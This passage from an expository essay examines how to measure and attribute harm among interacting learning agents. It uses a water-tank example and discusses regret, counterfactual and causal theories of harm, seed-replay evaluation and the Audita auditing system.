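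Other work adds an environment whose state changes, such as a tank that is sometimes full. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that in this setting, an opponent's bounded memory is not enough to make learning practical. The opponent must also follow a fixed rule for reacting, and must respond similarly to similar policies. Under these conditions, the paper gives algorithms whose policy regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves the same rate when the learner sees only part of the state, as long as short runs of observations are informative enough, and proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate.

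A population of learners may well break the condition that the rule stays the same. B's response to a quiet tank can change between round 10 and round 90 as B learns. Bounded memory covers this only if A's last few policies determine the state of B's learning.

### From the learner's own loss to someone else's

Regret measures how much a learner lost through its own choices, so every agent's regret can be zero even though C loses 600. With the earlier welfare figures, A gets 12 a round for draining the tank and 3 for leaving it alone, so it has no regret of either kind while it drains. C has no regret either, because it draws last and nothing it could have done would have filled the tank.

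The formulas for $L_{\text{fixed}}$ and $L_{\text{adjusted}}$ adapt the two comparisons by varying A's conduct and adding up C's rewards instead of A's. Holding B to its actual moves corresponds to external regret, and letting B react corresponds to policy regret.

Both kinds of regret are also measured against the best alternative, whereas $a^*$ here is a single alternative chosen in advance. If we searched for the alternative that was best for C, we might find that A could have pumped extra water into the tank, and we would then count its failure to do so as a harm. External regret also changes only the current round and leaves the learner's own past as it was, much like the stepwise baseline for side-effect penalties. At the tank this also gives 600, because the tank refills every round, but the figure would be different if leftover water stayed in the tank for the next round.

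A variant called calibrated regret is used mainly to judge pricing algorithms. To measure harm to others, however, any version of regret must be calculated from their results instead of the learner's own.

### Effects that pass through chosen agents

An analyst can hold some agents' responses fixed and let others vary. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through the reactions of particular agents. Its main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can accept or override it. If a different recommendation would have saved a patient who died, the reason may be that the other treatment was better, or that recommending it would have prompted the clinician to override the AI. The difference matters when judging the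 AI's original recommendation.

To isolate the clinician's part, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone reacts to it.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and everything happens as it did.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation and all its later actions are the actual ones, but the clinician does what she would have done in world 1.

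The clinician-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in world 3, given the record of what happened, minus its probability in world 2, which is either 1 or 0.

An older tool, the path-specific effect, switches off some of the arrows in a causal graph. One could let the clinician see the alternative recommendation while the patient's condition responds to the actual one, and keep the AI's later recommendations as they were. But this method uses only two worlds. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical state. The alternative recommendation might have changed the patient's condition and so changed when the clinician took over. Yet the path-specific effect is always zero, because the arrow from treatment to condition is off and the clinician never sees the condition the alternative would have produced. Switching that arrow back on can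 make the measure positive even when the clinician never overrides anything. World 3 avoids both errors because it takes the clinician's actions from a world in which everything responded normally.

The idea works well for the tank if we treat A's 100 rounds as one choice and use C's totals in place of probabilities. The reference is A leaving the tank alone. B stays idle when A drains, so to find the B-specific effect of A's draining, we keep A idle and make B idle too. C then gets 1,000 instead of 520, a gain of 480. The direct effect is a loss of 600, and $-600 + 480 = -120$, which is the whole adjusted-response loss. Reporting the two parts separately seems more useful than choosing between 600 and 120.

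However, the result depends on the starting point. If we start from the actual run and ask how A's holding off would have affected C only by changing what B does, A still drains the tank in world 3. The tank is then empty whatever B does, so the B-specific effect is zero. Both answers are correct, but only the first explains the gap between 600 and 120.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure in two simulations. In one, six agents moved through a graph of 13 nodes and tried to end up evenly spread over the last three. From 500 failed runs, they picked out 854 actions that would have turned failure into success with a probability of at least 0.75. They knew the right answers because they had built the causal model themselves. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the probabilities they assumed for agents acting at random were off by up to 0.05.

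The other simulation modeled sepsis care, with eight possible treatments and up to 20 rounds. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how much the clinician trusted the AI and collected 100 failed runs at each trust level. They found 9,197 alternative actions, by the AI or the clinician, with an effect on survival of at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent effect of a better recommendation therefore came from the clinician's reaction to it, even when the clinician was fairly trusting. At full trust, the average clinician-specific effect fell to zero, as expected, while the path-specific effect stayed positive.

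During the simulation, the AI and the clinician reacted using fixed policies they had learned beforehand. To extend the measure to B, an analyst would have to treat what B has learned so far as part of the state B responds to. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining their measure with the harm formula of Richens and colleagues to find how much harm an action does through a given set of agents.

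### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

So far the example has stipulated what B would have done, but some philosophers doubt that such questions always have a definite answer. On the standard view, "if A had left the tank alone, C would have got 520" is true only if C gets 520 in all the nearest possible worlds in which A leaves it alone. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* that this view combines badly with the counterfactual comparative account if physics involves chance.

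On several interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny probability that a dropped ball will hang in the air. Equally improbable events could change the course of any life. Suppose someone dies at 20. In three of the nearest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 and 6. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in agony, and the rest of her life is worth $-10$. Her death is then somewhere between a harm of 6 and a benefit of 10, so it isn't determinately a harm. Since almost any event has such worlds nearby, almost no event is determinately harmful.

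A milder version of the problem arises even if the laws of nature are deterministic. In another of Pitcovski and Peet's examples, Ruth plans to toss a coin at the next junction but dies before she gets there. Heads would probably have led her to treasure and tails to a gang of kidnappers. Under deterministic laws, something earlier would have had to be slightly different for her to survive, and different small changes would make the coin land differently. Pitcovski and Peet think a defender of the counterfactual account can accept this and give a range of values for her death.

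B's learning is more like Ruth's coin than the hanging ball, because many learning agents explore by trying actions at random. Whether B discovers the drain in round 21, in round 60 or never may depend on a few early random choices. In the simple model, C can't get less than 4 a round, so it could not have done worse without A. C's loss could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 600, but A's draining can't have benefited C. In a richer model, where B might have wrecked C's pump, A's draining could have left C better off.

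Most objections to counterfactual accounts of harm concern special cases, which limits their force. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. If this is right, changing the verdict in a few puzzle cases won't rescue the counterfactual account.

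### Replies, and what they cost

Defenders could insist that one possible world is always the nearest, as a brute fact, but then nobody could know which one it is. Pitcovski and Peet point out that the nearest world without a given famine might, for all we would know, be one in which a freak event leaves the famine's victims even worse off. It seems more promising to count an event as harmful if the victim does better in most of the nearest worlds without it, or to treat worlds with freak events as more distant. Another option is to let claims be true to a degree. If B would have left the tank alone in 30 of 100 equally near worlds, "C would have got 1,000" is true to degree 0.3.

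Pitcovski and Peet show that these replies give odd results when the freak event actually happens. Suppose someone's life is on course for a value of $-100$, and a process begins that would raise the value to 150. An event $E$ stops the process, but also makes possible a one-in-a-billion stroke of luck that raises the value to 200. Without $E$, the value would have been 150, so $E$ benefits the person by 50. If $E$ had not happened, the nearest worlds with $E$ would have lacked the stroke of luck and had a value of $-100$, so the absence of $E$ would have been a benefit of 250. The absence of $E$ would have benefited the person more than $E$ did, even though $E$ leaves the person better off.

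Such luck can occur without quantum physics. Pitcovski and Peet mention a South African lottery draw in December 2020 in which the numbers were 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and 20 ticket holders won. A learner that happens upon a strange strategy may put a whole population on an equally unusual course. Pitcovski and Peet conclude that rejecting the counterfactual account is the best option, but that it has a serious drawback, since they know of no other account that explains why death is a harm. The puzzle seems less serious when we choose between two policies, because we can compare 200 with 150 directly.

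A more practical reply is to replace the single outcome with probabilities. If B would have started draining in round $k$, with $k = 101$ if it never would have, C would have collected $10(k-1) + 4(101-k)$ without A. Subtracting the actual 400 leaves a loss of $6(k-1)$. The expected loss is therefore

$$6\,(\mathbb{E}[k] - 1)$$

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that B would have started in round 21 and a 0.1 probability that B would never have started. The expected value of $k$ is then 29, and the expected loss is 168. The formula of Richens and colleagues also averages over the possible outcomes of the default action, so it can be used without a single true answer about what would have happened.

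Expected loss no longer tells us how much better off C would actually have been, as the original account promised. In the example, that amount is either 120 or 600, but the average is 168. We also need to know where the probabilities come from. Averaging doesn't remove the odd result about $E$ either, since a one-in-a-billion stroke of luck hardly changes an average. For training or regulation, expected loss seems good enough, because a designer has to choose a policy before the chance events happen. A court that awards damages for one particular season may find it harder to accept.

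Working out compensation doesn't always require predicting what people would have done. *Compensating beneficiaries* discusses people who are harmed as a side effect of a rescue but are no worse off overall, and may even owe their lives to it. It argues that the relevant alternative is sometimes what agents ought to have done. If B had no right to drain the tank, the alternative for C is a full tank and C's loss is 600, however likely B was to break the rules. As with Feinberg's comparison for the negligent doctor, this method gives no answer until someone has settled who is entitled to the water.

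### Replaying the run with the same random seed

The problem seems not to arise with simulated agents. A computer produces its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same program with the same seed always gives the same result. An evaluator can run the tank once with A and once without, using the same seed. The second run shows exactly what the program would have done without A, and anyone can check it. The replay also removes the odd result about $E$. If we remove $E$ and then put it back with every random draw unchanged, the stroke of luck happens again and the value returns to 200.

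The answer still depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. Suppose B tries the drain with probability ½ in a given round, whether or not A has drained. The program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1. In one version, B tries the drain whenever $u$ is below ½. In another, B follows that rule only if A has drained, and if A has not, B tries the drain when $u$ is ½ or above. No record of B's behaviour would show which version the program uses. Suppose A drained, $u$ was 0.7, and B did nothing. If we replay the round with the same $u$ but without A, B stays idle in the first version and tries the drain in the second.

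Triantafyllou and colleagues face this difficulty in their calculations. They have no seed for a patient's history, so they draw random values that are consistent with the record, replay the run with the one change, and average over 100 draws. To get a unique answer, they assume that the possible results can be ordered so that a higher random value never gives a lower result. This assumption rules out the second version of B, but data alone can't show whether it is true or which order is right. When they deliberately used a wrong order in the graph simulation, the error was sometimes large. Their overall findings for sepsis, however, changed little under five other orders chosen at random.

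If all the agents draw their random numbers from one shared stream, removing A shifts every later number to a different agent. B's outcome can then change even if nothing A did affected B. Giving each agent its own stream prevents this.

Replaying a single seed can't show how typical its result is, which matters most when learning has several possible end points. Without A, B might learn to drain the tank, or B and C might learn to take turns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Liu and colleagues, learners might end up with 0.2 or 0.6 a round. We often can't predict a single result from theory. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that the play of two learners with sublinear policy regret approaches a set of equilibria but need not settle on any one of them. Their result is for two players, and they note that even defining a "reaction" becomes more complicated with three.

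Suppose an evaluator reruns the tank without A under 100 different seeds. In 70 runs B drains from round 21, which gives 120, and in the other 30 it never does, which gives 600. A replay with the original seed would give only one of these figures, and the average over all the runs is 264. Reporting both results with the number of runs behind each is more informative than any single figure. That split still depends on the starting policies and learning rates someone chose for the simulated agents. A's operator could get a lower figure by making B learn faster, so C's grower should have access to the simulator's settings as well as its results.

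## When another agent would have done the damage anyway

The faster B learns, the less C seems to lose because of A, and if B is fast enough the loss disappears. Suppose B already knows how to drain the tank before round 1, and does so in any round in which A leaves it alone:

$$D_B = 1 - D_A$$

As before, A drains in all 100 rounds, B stays idle, and C collects 400. If we take A away and let B react, C still collects 400, so the adjusted-response loss is 0. The fixed-response loss is still 600, because that comparison keeps B idle and the tank full.

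On the plain counterfactual comparative account, A did not harm C, because C would have been no better off if A had not drained the tank. B did not harm C either, because it never touched the tank. The account therefore implies that no agent harmed C, even though C's crop died. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives a human version of this pre-emption problem. You break my nose with your fist, but if you hadn't, somebody would have hit me with a baseball bat, which would have been worse. The account implies that your punch benefited me. It also makes the opposite mistake. If you invite me to a party that I enjoy, but I would otherwise have been invited to a concert that I would have enjoyed more, the account implies that you harmed me.

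Such cases probably arise on their own among learning agents, whereas philosophers have to construct them carefully, for example by adding a second assassin. When A stops draining, whatever made it worthwhile is still available, and any other agent that explores may find it.

The adjusted-response loss is therefore a poor penalty when several agents can replace each other. Suppose A and B would each drain the tank whenever the other stopped, and an engineer penalizes each for the adjusted-response loss it causes. A's penalty for draining is zero because B would drain the tank if A stopped, and if B took over, its penalty would be zero for the same reason. No penalty weight makes either of them stop, even though C would get 1,000 if both stopped.

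### Holding the backup still

The usual repair is to replace the but-for test with a better theory of causation. Beckers and colleagues use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which they put in contrastive form. An event $X = x$, rather than $X = x'$, causes an outcome $\varphi$, rather than $\varphi'$, if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set $W$ of variables such that, if we set $X$ to $x'$ and hold everything in $W$ at its actual value, we get $\varphi'$, which is incompatible with $\varphi$.
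- **AC3.** $X$ includes nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would do.

If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The variables in $W$ are called witnesses. An analyst may hold any of them fixed, but only at the values they actually had.

In the tank example, let $W$ contain only $D_B$, whose actual value was 0. Setting $D_A$ to 0 while holding $D_B$ at 0 gives $T = 1$ and $R = 10$. So A's draining caused C to get 4 instead of 10, even though B would have drained the tank otherwise. The calculation is the same as in the fixed-response comparison, but here it only has to show that A was a cause.

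In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let $H$ be the heart attack, $C$ the cannonball's impact and $D$ his death. With only these variables, freezing doesn't help, because the cannonball did hit him, and holding $C$ at 1 leaves him dead. Beckers and colleagues therefore add $S$, for his heart stopping, and $K$, for the cannonball killing him:

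$$S = H, \qquad K = C \land \neg S, \qquad D = S \lor K$$

The cannonball did not in fact kill him, so $K = 0$. If we remove the heart attack and hold $K$ at 0, Batman lives, so the heart attack is a cause of his death.

The result depends on including $K$ in the model. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that disputing them properly requires an explicit causal structure. The original tank example needs no extra variable because B never opened its valve. If B had opened it just after A and found the tank empty, the model would have to distinguish opening the valve from getting any water.

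### Three conditions for harm

Causing an outcome is not yet harming anyone. Beckers and colleagues add a utility function $u$ and a default utility $d$. Suppose that an act led to outcome $o$. It harms someone if

- **H1.** $u(o) < d$, so the person ends up below the default, and
- **H2.** the act, rather than some alternative, caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$.

The harm is *strict* if a third condition holds for the same alternative:

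- **H3.** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what the alternative would have led to with nothing frozen.

If Batman's default is being alive, the heart attack meets all three conditions. He ends up below the default, the heart attack caused his death, and he would have been no worse off without it. If C's default at the tank is the 5 a round it needs, then A strictly harmed C, because C got 4, A's draining caused it to get 4 instead of 10, and without A it would have got 4 anyway.

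With B frozen, the earlier formula for the amount of harm still gives 100, or 600 if the default is a full tank. The amount depends on B's plans only if we leave B free to react.

H3 matters when the backup would have been worse than what happened. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car can't stop in time to avoid a stationary car, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 if he were unhurt and 0 after a collision. Because the collision did not happen, we may hold that fact fixed when we imagine the car not swerving. Bob is then unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. But without the swerve, the car would really have collided, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can argue that its policy harmed Bob justifiably.

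Bob replies that he would have avoided both the fence and the other car if the system had alerted him. If we add an alert to the system's options, and he is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him. The two sides now disagree about whether alerting him was an option and what he would have done. A's operator could make the manufacturer's argument if B would have drained the tank and also broken C's pump. A would still harm C by draining the tank, but not strictly.

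### Blocking a causal path

Richens and colleagues combine their formula for harm with the idea behind path-specific effects, so that changing the action affects the outcome only through the causal paths the analyst chooses.

In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Let $a$ and $e$ be 1 if Alice and Eve rob him, and let $b$ be 1 if he still has his clubs:

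$$e = 1 - a, \qquad b = (1-a)(1-e)$$

If Alice holds off and Eve reacts, then $e = 1$ and Bob loses his clubs anyway, so the total harm is 0. To find the direct harm, we block the path from Alice to Eve, so that Eve behaves as if Alice had robbed Bob and $e$ stays at 0. Bob then keeps his clubs, so the direct harm is 1. Alice and Eve correspond to A and B at the tank, where the total harm is 0 and the direct harm is 600.

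The two methods agree here, but they differ in how to choose what to freeze. In the path-specific approach, the analyst picks the paths and reports the harm for that choice. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only that the dependence appears for some set of witnesses.

This difference appears in the earlier variant where A drains for 20 rounds and B copies it for the remaining 80. If we block A's influence on B, the harm is only 120, which leaves out the loss A caused by teaching B. The Halpern-Pearl test allows $W$ to be empty, so it can count the full loss of 600. Always ignoring effects that pass through other agents therefore identifies A's harm when B is waiting to take over, but misses most of the loss when B learned from A.

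### Identical models, opposite verdicts

Richens and colleagues also describe two cases that share a causal model but seem to call for different verdicts. In one, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, is following him through a market when she notices Eve, a better thief, doing the same. Alice takes $1 first, which prevents Eve from taking both dollars. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

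| | Robbery | Shooting | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Bob keeps $1 | Bob dies painlessly | 1 |
| Alice holds off and Eve acts | Bob loses $2 | Bob dies under torture | 0 |
| Alice holds off and Eve stays idle | Bob keeps $2 | Bob lives | 2 |

The direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0 in both cases. The definition from Beckers and colleagues doesn't separate the two cases either. If the default is 2, Alice harms Bob in both cases but strictly harms him in neither. Yet most people would say the thief harmed Bob, whereas Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) judge in *Causal Accounts of Harming* that the shooter did not harm him.

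Richens and colleagues conclude that no single causal formula handles both cases. They use the direct harm for the robbery and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to affect what Eve could do to him. So Alice's reason for acting determines which harm is relevant. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Perry that harm does not depend on fault, and it is hard to apply to a learning agent that may have no reasons in this sense.

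A more observable difference is whether Alice would act without Eve. In the shared model, she wouldn't. This is true of the shooter, but the thief was already following Bob and would presumably have robbed him anyway. We can test A the same way, by removing B and seeing whether A still drains the tank. An agent that drained it only to prevent something worse would stop. The test isn't foolproof, since a thief who robs only people whom others are about to rob would pass it.

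The two Alices may also differ in what else they could have done. The thief could have shouted a warning, which might have saved both dollars, while nothing the shooter could do would have kept Bob alive. If we add an effective warning to the model, the robbery becomes a strict harm and the shooting does not. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, rejects a similar move. He argues that failing to warn somebody is failing to benefit them, and that it is hard to see why an extra opportunity to help should make a harmless act harmful. But the thief could also have robbed Bob to keep the dollar from Eve and then handed it back, and returning his own dollar would hardly count as benefiting him. Likewise, if A drained the tank only to keep the water from B, it could pass the water on to C.

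### What each definition leaves to the modeller

The two teams have criticised each other at length. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful on Richens and colleagues' account, and that the account doesn't explain how to choose the paths. A modeller who is free to choose them can adjust the result.

Richens and colleagues answer that choosing the paths and the default action is part of specifying the question. They imagine a badly designed drug trial in which patients who get no treatment receive extra care. A researcher could ask how much better the treated patients do overall, or how much the drug itself helps them, setting the extra care aside. Neither answer is wrong, and the researcher can't use a definition of treatment effects to choose between the questions. They add that a default utility is also an input.

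This reply is fair, but it requires somebody to decide which question to ask before seeing the answer. For an agent like A, reporting both the direct and the total harm would leave less room for manipulation than choosing to report only one.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful. In their main example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The rival definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. With that fact fixed, the soldier would have lived if the officer had attempted the rescue. The definition therefore counts the officer's decision to stay on the bank as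 a cause of the death and a harm, although no rescue could have succeeded.

Choosing another default utility doesn't help. The sharpshooter who fired clearly harmed the soldier, so the default must be higher than the utility of being dead, and the officer's conduct then meets the same condition. We could let the default depend on whose conduct we are examining, but a default utility would then serve much the same purpose as a default action.

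In another example, Bob has $1, Alice steals some of it by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is the $1 he started with, he does not end up below it, so H1 is not met and the theft does not count as harm. Under the path-specific measure, Alice still harms him by the full amount she stole. Similarly, suppose a neighbour brings C water whenever A drains the tank, so that C gets 10 every round. Under H1, A then does not harm C if C's default is 10 or less. This may be right for compensation, since C is no longer short of anything, but it seems wrong if the aim is to discourage A.

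Default utilities can also change over time. Beckers and colleagues suggest that if Batman has bought his caddy, Robin, a set of golf clubs every season, Robin's default now plausibly includes the clubs. By similar reasoning, years of draining could lower C's default to 4 a round, and A's draining would then no longer count as harming C. As with default actions, it seems sensible not to let an agent's own past conduct set the default.

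Finally, the Halpern-Pearl test can take a lot of computation. B's 100 moves alone give $2^{100}$ sets that one could freeze, though in the tank example the obvious set is enough. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to have few variables in practice. Richens and colleagues doubt this, and point out that even their simple model of drug doses has continuous actions and outcomes, so nobody can check them all.

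### Comparing the act with doing nothing

Some philosophers would rather repair the counterfactual account than replace it. Immerman's worse-than-nothing account works well when the agent would otherwise have done something worse itself, as in the Bobby Knight case. If A drains the tank but would otherwise have drained it and also broken C's pump, the draining still counts as a harm, because C would have been better off if A had done nothing.

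When the backup is another agent, A no longer helps C by doing nothing. Immerman discusses a case in which he and a rival gangster, Rivaille, both have orders to kill a politician called Paul. If Immerman doesn't kill Paul, Rivaille will. Immerman kills Paul, and the account implies that this did not harm Paul. It also implies that A did not harm C in the tank example.

Immerman defends the verdict on Paul by comparing it with a rescue. If you break a pedestrian's legs by pushing her out of a drunk driver's path, you have benefited her, because she would otherwise have died. If the push sends her under another car and she dies anyway, you seem to have neither harmed nor benefited her. He also argues that killing someone slightly less painfully than they would otherwise have died does not harm them, so it would be strange if killing them in exactly the same way harmed them a great deal.

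The definition from Beckers and colleagues partly avoids this jump. A's draining would be a harm whether B would have left C with 3.9 or 4 a round, but it would be a strict harm only in the second case. The amount of harm would be the same in both cases, so only the label changes abruptly. A defender of Immerman could still find it odd that A's draining counts as a harm at all when it leaves C better off.

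For cases with several agents, Immerman also suggests asking whether a set of actions was harmful. In one example, two murderers work as a team. One gives the victim a toxin that causes unconsciousness and later agony and death, and the other then stabs the unconscious victim to death. Without the toxin, the victim would have been awake during the stabbing, and without the stabbing, the toxin would have caused a more painful death. Each act therefore left the victim better off, but the two together harmed the victim, who would have lived if neither murderer had acted.

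This probably doesn't help with the tank. Both murderers acted, but B did nothing to C, so the only act in the set is A's. If we remove it, B drains the tank. To get a full tank, we would also have to remove an act that B never performed. Neil Feit makes a related proposal that a group of events harms somebody if it is the smallest group without which they would have been better off. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* objects that the proposal rests on a mistake about which counterfactual comparison is relevant.

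Carlson considers another revision for actions, which compares each act with the best alternative open to the agent. An act harms someone if some alternative would have left them better off, and benefits them if none would. If A can only drain or hold off, C gets 4 either way, so A's draining counts as a benefit to C. Carlson notes that adding a condition could avoid such results: a beneficial act must also leave the person better off than some alternative would. A's draining would then be neither a harm nor a benefit to C, the same result as under the plain account.

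### Johansson and Risberg's reply to Immerman

Johansson and Risberg first criticised the worse-than-nothing account with cases close to pre-emption. In one, which they revisit in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library and Bobby chokes him. If Bobby had not choked him, he would have given Phil the right directions. If Bobby had done nothing, Phil would have walked into another building, where Bobby's brother Billy would have choked him. On the plain counterfactual account, Bobby harmed Phil, but on Immerman's account he didn't, because Phil would have been no better off if Bobby had done nothing.

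They still find this criticism fairly persuasive but concede that Immerman's verdict is defensible. Phil was already on his way to meeting Billy, and this had nothing to do with Bobby. A's operator could make the same argument if B was ready to drain the tank before A arrived. The argument is weaker in the original example, where B would have learned to drain the tank only after 20 quiet rounds. When A started, no process leading to a drained tank was under way, except in the sense that B was capable of learning.

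Johansson and Risberg consider their argument about simultaneous actions stronger. The account can count a pleasant song as a harm, and it can also miss an obvious harm. In one example, Alexandra kicks Brianna fairly hard while singing her a song that gives Brianna more pleasure than the kick gives her pain. Brianna would have been worse off if Alexandra had done nothing, so the kick doesn't count as a harm. Similarly, if A gave C more water by mending leaks than it took by draining, the draining would not count as a harm, even if A would have mended the leaks anyway.

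One natural repair is to compare what would happen if the agent did only the act in question with what would happen if it did nothing. The kick is then a harm and the song is not. Johansson and Risberg reply with a case in which someone is injected with two chemicals that cause great pleasure together but great pain separately. The revised account counts injecting either chemical as a harm, although the person receives both and feels great pleasure. An engineer who tests an agent's actions one at a time will make the same mistake whenever the actions are harmful alone but beneficial together.

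### Asking a better question, or asking about causes

Thieme (2024) argues in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* that the counterfactual account fails because it evaluates every act by the same criterion. Thieme holds that a situation raises questions about what is good for somebody, that only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on those questions, and that an account of harm should give these acts priority.

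In the tank example, one might say that C is affected only by whether the tank is full or empty, not by which agent empties it. B draining the tank would then not be a relevant alternative to A draining it. This gives the answer most people want, but a regulator would also need to know when a backup is relevant, since B plainly matters when deciding whether removing A would help C.

In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2025), Thieme goes further, arguing that no version of the counterfactual account adequately handles a new form of the problem. The argument relies on grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. Asking what grounds a fact is different from asking what would have happened otherwise.

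Causal accounts, on which harming somebody means causing them harm, seem to handle this case more easily, because A did empty the tank. Zhou's historical version relies on common-sense judgements about causes and sets aside simple counterfactual theories of causation. This is reasonable for a philosophical theory, but a program that monitors the tank needs an explicit test for causation.

Carlson and colleagues criticise causal accounts too. One of their cases, retold by Beckers and colleagues, concerns Barney, who has a painful disease. He can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. Taking both would cure him completely, taking only pill A would cure him partially, and taking only pill B would do nothing. He is misinformed and takes only pill A. This causes a partial cure, and he would have been better off with a complete one. On a simple causal account, he therefore harmed himself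 by taking pill A, even though he could not have been cured at all without it.

Beckers and colleagues avoid this because H2 compares the partial cure with what follows from not taking pill A. Barney would then not have been cured at all, whatever else we hold fixed, so pill A did not harm him. If they had defined harm as causing someone to fall below a default, without this comparison, and the default were full health, pill A would have counted as harmful. The example is therefore a problem for some causal accounts but not theirs. The shooting is harder for them because it still counts as a harm under their definition, though not a strict one.

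### An auditor that discards pre-empted causes

An auditor of real agents has to start from a record of what they did. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds the Halpern-Pearl test into such audits. Each agent signs its messages, cites the messages it is acting on, and states the effect each command should have. Someone then declares the bad outcome to investigate, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.

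The analysis begins with what Du and Chen call a production gate, which keeps a command only if its stated effect occurred and contributed to the bad outcome. If two robots receive orders to move a crate and one gets there first, the gate discards the other robot's order. The system then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining commands and gives each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. Finally, it reruns the incident without each suspected cause, holding the witnesses at their actual values, and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set margin.

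At the tank, B never sent a command, so the gate has nothing to discard, and the frozen witness is what identifies A as a cause. Du and Chen describe the rerun as evidence that removing the cause would have averted the outcome, but in cases like this it would have done so only if B had stayed idle. A regulator should not conclude from such a result that removing A would help C.

Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. They measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the correct ones, so 0 is a perfect result. Audita scored 0.000 on every type of incident, but most of the other methods also did well on pre-emption. Language models acting as judges and a method that removes one step at a time all scored between 0.000 and 0.017 on it.

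The gate was useful for pairs of incidents with identical transcripts. In one incident of each pair, either of two commands was enough to cause the accident. In the other, a lockout had stopped one of the commands from having any effect. A method that reads only the transcript must judge both incidents the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. Audita got both right because its record also shows which effects actually occurred.

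Du and Chen also used counterfactual reruns to work out the correct answers, so the perfect scores show only that Audita applies its definition of causation accurately. They would not persuade someone who rejects that definition. In a more demanding test, live language models acting as a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked together on school mathematics problems, some with injected faults. Without access to the correct answers to the problems, Audita had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for the best alternative, a method based on Shapley values. With the smallest model, the Shapley-based method was more accurate than Audita.

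Much of Audita's advantage comes from a list of duties that the operators register in advance. An agent counts as culpable only if it caused the outcome and breached one of its duties. Without the duties, Audita's error in the live test rose to 0.408. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, 69.8% of the verdicts on culpability changed. At the tank, nobody has decided who is entitled to the water, so Audita could identify A as the cause of C's loss but not as culpable.

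Audita also needs a system it can rerun exactly, including fixed model weights. A learning agent's weights change, so a rerun would have to reproduce its learning as well. Audita also misses influence that bypasses the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside those messages, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not blame anyone wrongly as a result. It would likewise miss the influence on B if B learned by watching the water level.

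Audita's computing time doubles with each extra candidate cause, so it can handle only about eight candidates if it must answer within a second. On existing logs that nobody can rerun, a stripped-down version did no better than language-model judges at identifying the responsible agent. Audita also can't assess harm that builds up gradually without a definite event, such as C's loss of 6 a round. An auditor would have to wait for something like the death of the crop.

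## When several agents cause a loss together

So far only A has drained the tank, with B in reserve. Now suppose that both open their valves in all 100 rounds, that neither reacts to the other, and that C again collects 400. How much each agent contributed depends on the plumbing. If the valves are wide, either one empties the tank alone, and the earlier equation still holds:

$$T = (1 - D_A)(1 - D_B)$$

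If the valves are narrow, it takes both to empty the tank:

$$T = 1 - D_A D_B$$

| | Loss avoided by stopping A | Loss avoided by stopping B | Loss avoided by stopping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide valves | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Narrow valves | 600 | 600 | 600 |

With wide valves, either agent alone would have emptied the tank, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that neither harmed C. The modified Halpern-Pearl test handles pre-emption by holding B's valve as it actually was, but here that valve was open, so the tank would be empty whatever A did. Only the two acts together pass the test. With narrow valves, the loss occurs only if both agents open their valves, so the counterfactual account implies that each harmed C by the full 600. These harms add up to 1,200, and a court that awarded damages on this basis would pay C's grower twice for the same loss. Fuel prices would fit the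 narrow-valve case if they rose only once two rival stations had both adopted pricing software.

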